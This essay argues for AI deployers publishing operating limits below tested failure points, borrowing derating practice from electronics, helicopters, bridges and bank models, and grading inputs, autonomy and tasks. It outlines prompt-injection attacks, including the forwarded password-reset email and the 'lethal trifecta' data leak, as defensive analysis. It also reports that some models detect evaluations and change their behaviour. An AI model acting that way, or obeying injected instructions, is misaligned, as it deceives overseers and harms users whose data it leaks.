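# Publishing rated operating envelopes for AI systems below their tested limits

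## What is a rated operating envelope, and who has proposed one for AI?

A rated operating envelope is the published set of conditions under which a system's maker or deployer says people may use it. These conditions stop short of the point at which tests show the system failing. A road bridge, for example, has a posted weight limit well below what calculations suggest it will bear. In September 2025, The Economist's leading article *Large Language Models and how to stop AI's 'lethal trifecta'* used the example of bridges to argue that AI systems should now have such limits too.

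The argument started from the fact that large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, pick their output at random from likely responses. Their makers can therefore lower the chance of a bad response but cannot remove it. The Economist compared these makers to Victorian engineers, who overbuilt because they could not trust the quality of their iron. An AI company might likewise use a more powerful model than the task needs, or it might cap the number of queries the system takes from external sources, with a tighter cap where a malicious query could do more damage.

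The proposal is only a few sentences long and includes no method for setting a limit and no view on who should set it. The Economist also conceded in passing that drivers are not always told a bridge's limit clearly. A rated operating envelope adds the publication of the limit. Should organisations that deploy AI systems publish limits below the point of tested failure, and would such limits work? These questions are difficult partly because several of the terms have a settled meaning in engineering and a looser one in AI.

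### Ratings, margins and who sets them

Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines a *rated value* in its 2001 entry as one established for a specified set of operating conditions. A rated operating envelope is the full set of those conditions. For an AI system, it might cover where the input comes from, which tasks the system takes on and how much it does without a person's approval.

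Derating means deliberately using something below its maximum rating to make failure less likely. In a Taylor & Francis handbook chapter, Michael Pecht and Iuliana Bordelon describe one way to derate hardware, by setting upper limits on operating loads below its rated capacity. The gap leaves room for errors in the stress calculations and for sudden surges such as voltage spikes. NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ships, calls the size of the reduction the "derating factor" and applies it in critical uses or in extreme environments that the normal rating does not cover. So a manufacturer may rate a part below its failure point, and the buyer may then derate it for a harder job.

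A safety factor is the load at which something fails divided by the load it is rated to carry. A shelf that collapses at 90 kilograms and is rated for 30 has a safety factor of three. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) reserve the term "safety margin" for the difference between the two loads, which is 60 kilograms for the shelf.

In AI, the manufacturer's counterpart is the provider, which develops a model or system and supplies it to others, and the buyer's is the deployer, which uses it in its own product or work. The AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, divide the roles a little differently. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes, while a firm that puts a system on the market under its own name is a provider, even if another company developed it. The Act also defines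 a system's "intended purpose", which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions and sales material. An operating envelope would fit easily into those instructions, but a provider can meet the definition with conditions that extend to the point of failure, while a conservative rating must leave a margin below it.

People learn where an AI system fails mostly from evaluations, which are structured tests of what the system does under stated conditions. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model or product and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A system card mainly records findings, so someone still has to decide what use a rating should permit based on them.

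The Economist wrote its leader in response to prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in content the system reads cause it to act against its user's wishes. In *Why AI systems might never be secure*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the magazine's account of the name, which he and others coined independently in the summer of 2022. Ftrain quotes his classic example of a digital assistant with access to its owner's email. A stranger emails to say that the owner wants the latest password-reset messages forwarded, and the assistant may forward them.

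### Two meanings of "tested limit"

"Tested limit" could mean either the point at which a system failed in testing or the highest level tested without failure. If an engineer loads a beam to ten tonnes and it holds, for example, the engineer knows that it can carry ten tonnes but not where it would fail. To avoid confusion, it is better to keep "tested limit" for the point at which evaluations show failures above an accepted rate, and to call the highest level tested without such failures the "edge of testing".

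A tested limit depends on what failure rate someone has chosen to accept. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on statistical certification, notes that no major jurisdiction has fixed acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and calls for a public process like the one that gave aviation its standard of one in a billion. Until then, each deployer has to pick its own figure. Two deployers with identical test results could honestly report different tested limits, so a rating is hard to interpret unless the accepted failure rate appears next to it.

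The limit of testing matters because a lack of recorded failures in untested conditions is not evidence of safety. Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk, where the odds of a bad outcome are known, from epistemic uncertainty, where the odds are unknown or only partly known. If the training data contain no examples from some region of possible inputs, a model's behaviour there depends on assumptions built into its design, and they warn that a classifier's usual confidence measure means little there.

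*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a case from a Vietnamese commercial bank. An AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) was screening new customers in a trial that ran alongside the bank's normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. Someone who had seen only the 27 correct cases would have had no reason to suspect the fault.

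A conservative rating has to stay within both the tested limit and the edge of testing. A deployer who considers only the tested limit may extend the rating to conditions where no failures have been recorded only because nobody has looked for them. Considering only the edge of testing may let in conditions in which testers found bad results. Combinations of conditions are especially easy to get wrong. For example, a system may pass with untrusted input under close supervision and with trusted input and no supervision, but neither result covers untrusted input with no supervision.

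Nobody can list every situation that a general-purpose system might meet, so a claim to have tested 80% of cases has no denominator. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) borrows an approach from automated driving, in which testers first declare a bounded space of operation, then sample it in a structured way and claim coverage of that space alone. Testers using this approach define an envelope before testing as well as after it.

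Neither the tested limit nor the rated limit is fixed. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection were declining over time, though with a caveat about sophisticated attackers. A limit measured on last year's model may therefore be too strict for this year's. A measured limit may also be too lenient. According to a press release from AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Such models may fail under milder conditions than the tests suggest, which is a fairly direct argument for leaving a margin below the tested limit.

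### An invented example

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that reads messages, drafts replies and files documents. The company and its test results are invented.

| Condition | Test result | Inside the rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal mail, a person approves each action | Passed | Yes |
| Mail from outside, a person approves each action | Passed | No |
| Mail from outside, no approval | Failed | No |
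| Calendar invitations from outside | Never tested | No |

The third row is beyond the tested limit and the fourth was not tested, so any careful deployer would leave both out. The rating is conservative because it also excludes the second row, where the assistant passed. The company rates the assistant for internal mail only. It might reason that real attackers will be more inventive than its testers were, or that an employee approving the two-hundredth action of the week will not read it as closely as a tester did. The drawback is that staff who deal mainly with customers get little use from the assistant.

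The table has no safety factor, and it is hard to see how it could, because categories such as internal and outside mail are not multiples of one another. The company has instead stepped down from one category to a safer one. This is cruder than dividing a breaking load by three, although with enough test data the company could attach failure rates to each row.

### How the idea reached AI

Safety factors entered the machine learning literature at least as early as 2016, with Varshney and Alemzadeh. They took four general strategies from safety engineering and looked for counterparts in machine learning. One strategy was "safety reserves", which covers factors and margins. Their version operates inside training. Let θ stand for what is unknown about how the data in use will differ from the training data. A model h then has an expected cost of error R(h, θ), and $R^*(\theta)$ is the expected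 cost for the best model that someone could have built knowing θ in advance. The designer looks for an h that keeps the worst case of the ratio small:

$$\max_{\theta} \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$$

The ratio of the two costs serves as a safety factor, and the difference between them serves as a safety margin. This approach produces a more cautious model but no guidance on where to use it. The same paper places posted warnings under a separate strategy, procedural safeguards. A rated operating envelope in effect combines the two strategies.

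The other half of the idea, the conditions of use, came from automated driving, where engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending this concept to AI in general. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Khlaaf thought the same was true of general-purpose models, whose risks nobody can assess for every conceivable task at once. Aviation regulators avoid that problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. Khlaaf also warned against borrowing too freely from hardware engineering, whose methods assume that parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures trace back to design, which makes it hard to apply derating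 to AI unchanged.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) describe a "margin of safety" for general-purpose AI in their catalogue of risk measures, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. The margin is between the current version of a model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities, and developers can track it through the model's performance on component or proxy tasks. Gipiškis and colleagues suggest more frequent inspections where a large margin is impractical. They list limits on the scope of deployment as a separate entry, with no margin attached.

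The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which became final in July 2025, uses a margin in much the same way. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, providers of the most advanced models apply a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Providers must also report to the EU's AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for the decision would no longer hold. This is quite close to an envelope, but its purpose is to inform a release decision, and a provider can send the report through a secure channel without showing it to users.

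Two months later, a leader in The Economist applied the safety margin to everyday use instead of release. Willison soon responded in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*. He mostly agreed that builders should think in terms of tolerances and redundancy, but objected to this approach for security, where an attacker will look for the one attempt in a hundred that gets through.

In 2026 the word "envelope" became common in papers about agents. Tuan and Sanyal define an "Agent Operational Envelope" as the formally specified space within which an agent is certified to operate, and tie it to a certificate for a particular version. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that an agent should recognise when a request falls outside its assessed domain and then halt, refuse or escalate. In these schemes, an agent may be forbidden to do things it is able to do. *A Three-Layer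 Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that could navigate a crowded hospital corridor but is barred by hospital policy from doing so at certain hours.

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, come closest to proposing a derated limit. They state that an organisation may authorise less than it could technically support. In their example of a fictional bank, a new source of bills stays outside the assistant's envelope until the bank has closed the gaps in its checks. However, they do not require a margin or offer a way to calculate one. The envelope is part of the bank's deployment record, and customers are not notified of it. There is also no evidence yet that the method improves deployment decisions, a question Cuneo and colleagues leave to future empirical work.

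## How do other fields set limits below what they have tested?

Cuneo and colleagues let an organisation authorise less than its system can do, but they do not say how much less. Other fields have had to set the size of that gap. Engineers who work with electronics, helicopters and steel have fairly settled figures, while bank supervisors have relied more on judgement. The fields differ mostly because some know more than others about how their products fail.

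### Electronic parts

Spacecraft designers run parts below their maximum ratings because nobody can replace a burnt-out capacitor in orbit. NASA's *EEE Parts Derating*, a guidance note from the Goddard Space Flight Center, gives typical limits for electrical, electronic and electromechanical parts as fractions of those ratings.

| Part | Typical maximum in use |
|---|---|
| Capacitors | 60% of rated voltage |
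| Resistors | 60% of rated power |
| Semiconductor devices | 50% of rated power, 75% of rated voltage, 110 °C at the junction |
| Microcircuits | 75% of rated power, 80% of rated voltage, 100 °C at the junction |
| Relays and connectors | 50% of rated current |

The junction is the active region inside a chip. Under these limits, a designer may put no more than 30 volts across a capacitor rated for 50 volts.

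Lower stress lengthens life because heat and voltage speed up the slow physical and chemical changes that eventually ruin a part. For heat, engineers usually describe the relation with the Arrhenius equation, which compares a part's expected life *t* at two absolute temperatures *T*:

$$\frac{t_1}{t_2} = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_1}-\frac{1}{T_2}\right)\right]$$

Here $E_a$ is the activation energy, roughly the barrier that the damaging process has to overcome, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. NAVSEA's rule of thumb is that, for failure mechanisms with an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts, every 10 °C rise at the junction cuts a microcircuit's life roughly in half. The equation gives a somewhat smaller reduction, by a factor of about 1.9 near room temperature and 1.5 near 90 °C. Designers can use either one to estimate roughly how much longer a chip will last if it runs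 cooler.

A designer could also calculate the permitted stress from a reliability target, and NASA points to a military handbook of failure-rate models for doing so. But NASA has generally preferred fixed percentages for each type of part, which spare the designer long calculations. ECSS's *Derating* (2021), a standard that European space agencies and manufacturers share, ties its limits to mission length and average temperature where possible.

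ECSS also separates the manufacturer's rating from the user's derated limit, two figures that people often confuse. A part's data sheet normally gives only the rating, so a buyer who reads nothing else sees only the higher figure.

The margin between them mainly covers variation. Parts of the same type differ in strength from one manufacturer to another and even from one batch to another, and the stress in a circuit fluctuates too. ECSS draws strength and stress as two overlapping distributions. Failures occur in the overlap, where an unusually weak part meets an unusually high stress. If both distributions are bell curves, the chance of failure is

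$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu_R-\mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_S^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the average strength and stress, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_S$ are their standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that strength averages 100 units and that both standard deviations are 10. At an average stress of 80, about 8% of parts fail. At 60, only about 0.2% do. But if the strength of the parts varies twice as much, the failure rate at 60 climbs back to nearly 4%. The same 60% rule can therefore give very different protection, depending on how consistent the parts are. ECSS applies its percentages only to components that have come through rigorous testing. For families of parts that it left out for lack of test data and failure history, users have to consult a reliability specialist.

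A margin can be too large. ECSS warns that too much derating leads to oversized components, with extra cost, volume and weight. NAVSEA advises engineers to derate only enough to improve reliability, and "only once throughout the application cycle". It gives no reason for the second rule, but repeated derating compounds. If a parts engineer, a circuit designer and a system integrator each hold back 20%, the part ends up running at about half its rating, and perhaps none of them knows. A company that builds on another firm's AI model could likewise add a margin without knowing that the provider already has, or leave none because it wrongly assumes the provider did.

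NAVSEA accepts that a severe environment may call for a lower limit. It allows the junction of a digital chip in a sealed package to reach 125 °C in a protected setting, 110 °C in a normal one and 100 °C in a severe one. For plastic-packaged chips with no built-in way to spread heat, it lists 70 °C for protected settings and leaves the columns for harsher settings blank, so in effect those chips have no rating there.

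### Helicopters

Electronics firms can destroy some parts to learn where the rest will fail, but test pilots can't do this with a helicopter. Aviation regulators therefore measure the margin from a point other than failure.

Every helicopter has a never-exceed speed. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating Limitations* requires manufacturers of smaller helicopters to set it no higher than 0.9 times the lowest of several maximum speeds. These include the speeds used in the structural design, the highest speed shown in vibration and flutter work (flutter is a self-reinforcing shaking of a structure in moving air), and the highest speed shown to be safe as the rotor blade tips approach the speed of sound. The Code's *Never-exceed speed* section applies the same factor to larger, transport-category helicopters. If the lowest of these speeds is 150 knots, the published limit can be no more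 than 135 knots.

Where the 150 knots comes from a test flight, it is the highest speed tested and not a tested limit, because nobody has flown fast enough to find out where the rotor fails. The true margin before failure could be barely more than 10% or much more. The margin does guarantee that a pilot who exceeds the limit by up to 11% is still flying at a speed that someone has checked.

The manufacturer chooses the limit in the design and supports it with flight tests, according to *AC 27-1A* (1997), guidance for certification staff from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. A later edition, the FAA's *Certification of Normal Category Rotorcraft* (2008), has replaced it. *AC 27-1A* also describes how the 0.9 factor for blade tips arose. Tests in cold weather had shown that shock waves near the tips could increase loads and vibration and make the rotor unstable.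 The FAA adopted the factor as policy, and it became part of the regulation in 1984. Because the trouble can start with little or no warning and grow very quickly, the FAA does not let manufacturers extrapolate beyond the highest tip speed, relative to the speed of sound, that they have demonstrated.

The size of the margin depends on what is being limited. When a helicopter descends without engine power, its rotor speed may be at most 95% of the highest speed that both tests and design support. The FAA requires no percentage margin for altitude, so a manufacturer may set the limit at the highest altitude at which a test flight has shown that critical systems work.

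The regulators also gave up some precision to keep the limit usable. The safe speed changes with altitude, temperature, weight and rotor speed, but the published limit may depend on only two of these at a time. The FAA wanted a single pilot to work out the correct figure with little mental effort. Helicopters with an air-data computer may use more variables if the display is unambiguous. They also need a simpler method for when the computer fails, which usually gives a more conservative limit.

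### Steel and bridges

In Civil Engineering Source, a publication of the American Society of Civil Engineers, the engineer Chad Morrison gives the safety factors for steel as 1.67 for yielding (permanent deformation) and 2.00 for rupture (breaking). A factor of 1.67 lets a designer use at most 60% of the load at which the steel would yield. The factors reflect how likely each failure is and whether it is ductile or brittle. Steel that yields usually sags before it gives way, which leaves people some time to notice, whereas a rupture can be sudden.

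Designers calculate a structure's strength from laboratory tests on steel samples, so part of the margin has to cover differences between the design and the finished structure. Morrison's example is the Boston molasses tank that collapsed in 1919, drowning 21 people. The owner had specified a safety factor of 3, but steel was scarce in wartime and the fabricator used thinner plate, which reduced the actual factor to about 1.8. That was still well above 1, but three years of filling and emptying had weakened the tank through metal fatigue, and the fermenting molasses had probably begun to release gas. The owner never hired an engineer or inspector to check the finished tank, and had it painted brown to hide the leaks.

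A bridge's posted weight limit, the example that The Economist borrowed, takes such deterioration into account. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) sets out the usual US method in its *Manual for Bridge Evaluation*. Engineers inspect the bridge, estimate the present strength of each main member and calculate a rating factor for a standard truck:

$$RF = \frac{C-\gamma_D D}{\gamma_L L}$$

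*C* is the member's capacity, *D* is the effect of the bridge's own weight, and *L* is the effect of the truck, with an allowance for bouncing. The two $\gamma$ terms are load factors, which build in the margin. Suppose a member has a capacity of 100 units, and that after applying the load factors the bridge's own weight takes up 40 and the truck would need 80. The rating factor is the remaining 60 divided by 80, or 0.75. The rating factor for the whole bridge is the lowest among its members. If it is below 1, the owner has to strengthen the bridge or restrict its traffic.

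To turn the rating factor into a number for the sign, AASHTO's newer method uses the weight *W* of the standard truck:

$$\text{posted limit} = \frac{W}{0.7}\,(RF-0.3)$$

For a 25-ton truck and a rating factor of 0.75, the posted limit would be about 16 tons. Multiplying the two numbers would give nearly 19. The formula is deliberately stricter for weaker bridges, partly to allow for drivers who ignore the sign. At a rating factor of 0.3, the limit falls to zero and trucks of that type may not cross.

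The bridge's owner, usually a state or local authority, still has to choose which load limit to post. AASHTO's older methods give the same bridge an "inventory" rating, for loads it can carry indefinitely, and a higher "operating" rating, for the most it should ever carry. In one version, these ratings allow 55% and 75% of the steel's yield stress. States differ in which level they use for posting, so two identical bridges could have different posted limits even if neither owner made a mistake.

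### Bank models

Banks use models to estimate figures such as how many borrowers will default. Of the four cases, these models are the closest to an AI system because they have no breaking load.

For fifteen years, the main US text on model risk in banking was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Supervisors expected a bank to test a model with extreme inputs to find where it became unstable, and to compare the model's forecasts with actual outcomes. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or allow its use only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them.

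The supervisors also recommended "informed conservatism", which meant shifting a model's inputs or outputs in the cautious direction. For example, a bank whose model predicts that 2% of loans will default might set aside enough money for 3%. The bank chose the size of the adjustment, which was meant to cover model errors that it could not measure precisely.

The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that picking an extreme point on a predicted distribution is not conservative if the distribution is wrong, and that an assumption that starts out cautious may not stay so. They therefore expected banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed, and to tell the model's users about it. They also warned that users may start to discount the output of a model that is too conservative. An AI deployer who calls a limit conservative should likewise have to define and measure that conservatism and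 tell users about it, since the word means little without a measurement.

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which contains no enforceable standards and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance still gives limits on use as one example of a control for when a bank has to use a model before validating it. It drops the passages on informed conservatism but still mentions "overlays", or adjustments to output, for models that no longer perform as expected. The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from its scope as "novel and rapidly evolving". In a bulletin issued the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said that regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use both.

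British supervisors have kept more of the older approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), in effect since May 2024, has five principles, including one on mitigating model risk. The accompanying policy statement, *PS6/23*, calls model adjustments an important risk management tool. The regulator's earlier draft, *Model risk management principle for banks* (2022), was stricter about limits on use. It would have required a bank to set a maximum tolerance for a model's deviation from expectations, and to restrict the model's use once staff escalated a breach. After consultation, the regulator made the principle on escalation less prescriptive.

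### Using a part beyond its rating

A conservative rating sometimes excludes a use that would have been safe. In electronics, equipment manufacturers address this by uprating, which means testing a part outside the temperature range its maker guarantees and using it there if it performs well enough. NAVSEA's *Uprating* gives the example of a part rated for 0 °C to 70 °C in equipment that runs at 80 °C.

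NAVSEA allows this only for the operating temperature range. The maximum ratings for voltage, current and junction temperature still apply, however well the part does in tests. The temperature range largely reflects what the maker chose to warrant. The range of 0 °C to 70 °C was already standard in the 1950s, before microcircuits existed. NAVSEA thinks engineers probably adopted it to control failures from leakage currents in early transistors, and it evidently stayed in use after that reason no longer applied.

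An equipment manufacturer that uprates a part will probably have to derate something else, perhaps by running the chip more slowly, and may have to add cooling. It also takes over responsibility for safety and performance from the part's maker. A similar arrangement could make conservative AI ratings easier to accept. A deployer that found a provider's envelope too narrow could test its own use, publish a wider limit and take responsibility for the results.

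### A failure that nobody had analysed

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had treated the wind as a steady sideways push, and the bridge could withstand a much greater push than it received that day. But he had not analysed how the wind would affect a deck that was already moving.

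The deck was very flexible because it was shallow and only 39 feet wide, with a main span of 2,800 feet. It had bounced in light winds from the start, and people called it Galloping Gertie. On the day of the collapse it began to twist. Each twist changed the airflow around the deck in a way that strengthened the next twist, until the supports broke and the span fell.

The engineers who investigated the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse for the federal government concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers of the time normally considered. A larger safety factor against the wind's sideways push would probably not have saved it, because the twisting that destroyed it depended more on the deck's shape and stiffness than on its strength. Engineers then tested models of new suspension bridges in wind tunnels, and the replacement at Tacoma had a wider deck and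 a deep, open truss. Helicopter manufacturers must now account for vibration and flutter, a oscillation driven by airflow, when they set a never-exceed speed.

### What a margin needs

Setting a limit below the tested one requires a stress that can be measured both in the test and in use. An engineer can read volts, knots or tons off an instrument, multiply them by 0.6 or 0.9 and get a meaningful number. The conditions that strain a bank model, such as an unfamiliar market, have no such scale, which is largely why supervisors had to rely on judgement. It is not clear that the stresses on AI systems are any easier to measure.

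A margin also depends on a known relation between stress and failure. The 60% rule for capacitors works because tests have shown that failures become rarer as voltage falls. Where engineers lack this knowledge, they tend not to rely on percentages, as with ECSS's treatment of parts with no failure history and the FAA's ban on extrapolation. The designer of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge knew the relation for one kind of failure, but not for the kind that occurred. Lower operating values are also not always safer. A helicopter descending without power needs its rotor to turn fast enough, because at low speeds the blades bend upwards and come under high stress. The regulations therefore also set a minimum rotor speed, which must be at least 105% of the lowest speed that tests and design support.

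Finally, a figure has to mean the same in use as it did in the test. Airspeed limits can fail this requirement. As Flying explains, flutter in aeroplanes depends on true airspeed, the actual speed through the air, while most personal aircraft have their never-exceed speed in indicated airspeed, which the instrument derives from air pressure. In thinner air, the same indicated airspeed corresponds to a higher true airspeed. If flutter always began at the same true airspeed, a pilot flying at the indicated limit would lose a 10% margin set at sea level by about 7,000 feet.

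## What could limits on inputs, autonomy and tasks look like?

A deployer can check who wrote the content an AI system reads, how much the system does without human involvement and what kind of task it is doing, even though there is no equivalent of an airspeed indicator. The deployer can divide each of these into grades and rate the system for only some of those grades. These limits are useful if two people inspecting the same deployment would agree on whether it was within them. "Trusted sources only" is too vague for that, but the deployer could instead specify "files in one named folder that twelve employees can edit".

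### Input sources

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as a single run of text, so it cannot reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from those of a stranger whose web page it is summarising (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). It therefore makes sense to grade an input by who can write to it.

| Source | Who can write to it | What an inspector can check |
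|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions | One signed-in person | Login records |
| Vetted internal files | Named employees, with a second person reviewing changes | Edit permissions and change history |
| Outside email and uploads | Anyone who knows the address | Whether mail from an unknown sender reaches the system |
| The open web | Anyone | Whether the system can reach sites beyond an approved list |

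The grade should depend on who wrote the text, even after it is copied elsewhere. A customer's complaint is still outside content after an employee pastes it into an internal ticket. Some tools also give access to content of different grades. Willison describes one that connected AI agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It could read both the owner's private code and public bug reports that any stranger could file.

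The user does not always belong at the top of the scale. An office assistant takes instructions from an employee, but a shop's chatbot takes them from members of the public, some of whom may want refunds they are not owed.

Because the model reads everything together, the safest rule is to give a whole session the lowest grade of anything in it. The drawback is that a single web search would move an internal assistant to the bottom grade until someone started a new session. The rule also has to cover the system's tools, since their descriptions and results enter the same text. In Cuneo and colleagues' fictional bank, staff scan the tools before release and permit only approved versions.

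### Autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developer has designed it to work without the user. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult someone before each step therefore has less autonomy than a simple one that runs calculations unattended all day. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role.

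| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, and waits for approval of anything it suggests | Plan and run the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the task, asking for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
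| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approve, reject or supply a password |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision itself | Read the logs and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues describe how an agent would handle a request for a research report on generative AI at each of the five levels. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user browses. At level 3, it might ask what the user wants from the finished report, whereas at level 4 it picks a format and asks only for a yes or no. At level 5, it delivers the report.

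The table's last column is the most useful for a rating because an inspector can test it. For example, they can try to take over the agent's work, or leave a request for approval unanswered and see whether the agent goes ahead.

Level 4 is the hardest to define because it depends on which actions count as consequential. Feng and colleagues accept that an agent may not judge this reliably, so a published limit should list the actions that need approval. They also worry that a bored user will approve everything.

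Draft legislation in Utah tries to deal with that by defining the review. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft sorts clinical AI by what the system can do before a clinician decides. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision. A "directive" system can act before anyone reviews its decision, as long as it follows an approved protocol. The label "integrated autonomous" covers systems that make diagnoses, give treatment or write prescriptions with no "meaningful review". A review is meaningful only if a provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, so approving forty prescriptions with one click would presumably not count. The state office behind the draft has asked for feedback, so the wording may change.

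A rating should describe the level of autonomy in words, because the level numbers are not standard. In Feng and colleagues' scale, a level 2 agent shares the work with its user. In Cuneo and colleagues' scale, it needs a person's approval for every consequential action. In Tuan and Sanyal's scale, it acts alone within set bounds unless its confidence falls too low.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose a digital certificate that caps the level at which an agent may operate. It would come from an outside body, which could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the AI evaluator METR, or a company. The developer would give this body a private working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests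 and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case.

The certificate would cover one set of technical specifications (the model, its prompts and its tools) in one environment. Giving the agent a new tool or moving it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, though a minor update might go through faster. Other developers and their agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

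Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" for finding an agent's level. The tester sets a pass mark and has the agent attempt the tasks with no help. If it passes them all, it is at level 5. If not, a standby user offers approvals and rejections (level 4), then advice (level 3), and so on until the agent passes. Reaching level 1 takes five rounds, so a tester may prefer to start at the level they expect.

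One weakness of using the procedure to set a safety limit is that it treats different kinds of failure alike. One agent might fail the unaided round because it stopped to wait for approval, and another because it went ahead without waiting and got the task wrong. Both would move down a level, although only the first showed restraint. A certifier would need to look at how an agent failed as well as whether it did.

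The cap has no built-in margin. A deployer could add one by running an agent certified for level 4 at level 3. It is unclear how much protection a single step gives, and the step from level 5 down to level 4 may give very little. Feng and colleagues point out that if an agent can earn money after one click of approval, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no click.

### Types of task

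A limit on tasks should state the field, the length, how far someone can undo the result, and the worst plausible harm.

A task limit that names only a field is too broad. Khlaaf lists 17 fields, from conservation to defence, and calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. "Human health", for instance, covers both appointment reminders and drug doses, so a deployer has to name the permitted actions within a field. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the technology, distinguishes drafting a set of medical orders for a clinician to approve from placing an order. Access rights are not enough to define the permitted actions, because a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains.

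Task length matters because errors compound. If every step of a task has a 99% chance of success and the steps are independent, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a fifty-step task about 61%. Real steps are not independent, since an agent may notice an earlier mistake or build on it. Software can easily count steps, running time and spending, so length is the simplest task limit to check.

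Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, propose a more careful version of reversibility, which they call recoverability, for machines that act on patients' bodies, such as one that repositions a patient in bed. They ask whether staff would detect a failure, whether they could interrupt it, whether they could reverse it or make up for it clinically, and whether its consequences are bounded. The same questions apply to a shop's refunds. Would someone notice a wrong payment that day? Could they stop it before the money left, or get it back afterwards? What is the most it could cost?

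Liu and Liu hold that competence is necessary for permission to operate, but not sufficient. A machine that did well in nearly every test might still have to stay switched off because nobody could recover from its rare failures. This standard is stricter than one based on failure rate alone, and probably better for physical tasks, though they acknowledge that their framework still needs to be tested empirically.

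The worst plausible harm should include the total across all the system's actions. A limit of £50 per refund still allows a loss of £50,000 if a thousand refunds go wrong overnight, so Cuneo and colleagues want the deployment decision to cover total exposure. What counts as plausible is a matter of judgement, so the deployer should also publish the scenario it assumed.

### Why the limits have to work together

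Suppose that a deployer grades inputs as *x*, autonomy as *y* and tasks as *z*, with higher numbers being riskier, and sets a separate maximum for each. It has then permitted every combination in the set

$$\{(x,y,z) : x \le x_{\max},\; y \le y_{\max},\; z \le z_{\max}\}$$

The set includes the combination in which inputs, autonomy and tasks are all at their maximum. A serious failure is most likely there, and tests that vary one dimension at a time never reach it.

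The best-known example is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Each is ordinary by itself, but when an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in something the agent will read, and the agent may fetch the private data and send it out. The GitHub tool had all three, since it could also publish proposed code changes that contained private material. By June 2025, Willison had listed more than a dozen affected products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

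The vendors fixed nearly all of these promptly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. They removed one of the three conditions rather than relying on the model to resist. That does not help users who combine tools from different makers, because they can recreate the trifecta without any vendor knowing. "No external communication" is also harder to specify than it sounds, because an agent can leak data by requesting a web page, loading an image or giving the user a link to click.

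Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned much the same idea into an operating limit. Until research finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

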